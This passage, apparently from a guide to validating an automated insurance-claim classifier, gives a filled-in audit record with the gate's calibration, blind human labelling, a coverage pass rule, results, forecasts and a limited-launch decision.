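The insurer should fill in the first eight rows of the record below before anyone sees a label. It should store the claim numbers, scores, prediction sets, labels and code with the record so that another team can repeat the random draw, recompute the counts and relabel some of the claims.

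| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Gate | Model, prompt and parser versions; twelve categories; threshold 0.91 |
| Calibration | 500 fresh claims, unused in training or tuning; 482nd smallest score |
| Rate and unit | Coverage, counting each claim once |
| Target and tolerance | 95 percent overall, with 80 percent power to detect 92 percent; for phone photos, 80 percent power to detect 90 percent |
| Traffic | All 4,000 claims from four weeks in shadow mode |
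| Sample | 416 claims drawn at random, plus 66 extra photos for the photo test only; random seed stored |
| Labelling | Two people per claim, without access to the gate's output; a third settles disagreements |
| Rule | Pass with at most 28 misses in 416 overall and 13 in 170 photos |
| Result | 20 misses overall, so 95.2 percent coverage (exact 95 percent interval 92.7 to 97.0); 9 misses among photos |
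| Automatic decisions | 270 of 416, with 16 wrong; about 30 wrong under random escalation |
| Forecast per 1,000 claims | 295 to 405 escalations and 20 to 65 wrong automatic decisions, before the exception below |
| Handlers | Not yet tested with shortlists; trial begins with the limited launch |
| Decision | Passed for coverage; limited launch, with claims whose only category is water damage going to handlers until a new sample settles their error rate |
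| Next audit | In three months, or after any change in the table above |
| Responsible | Names of the people who ran the test, labelled the claims and approved the launch |
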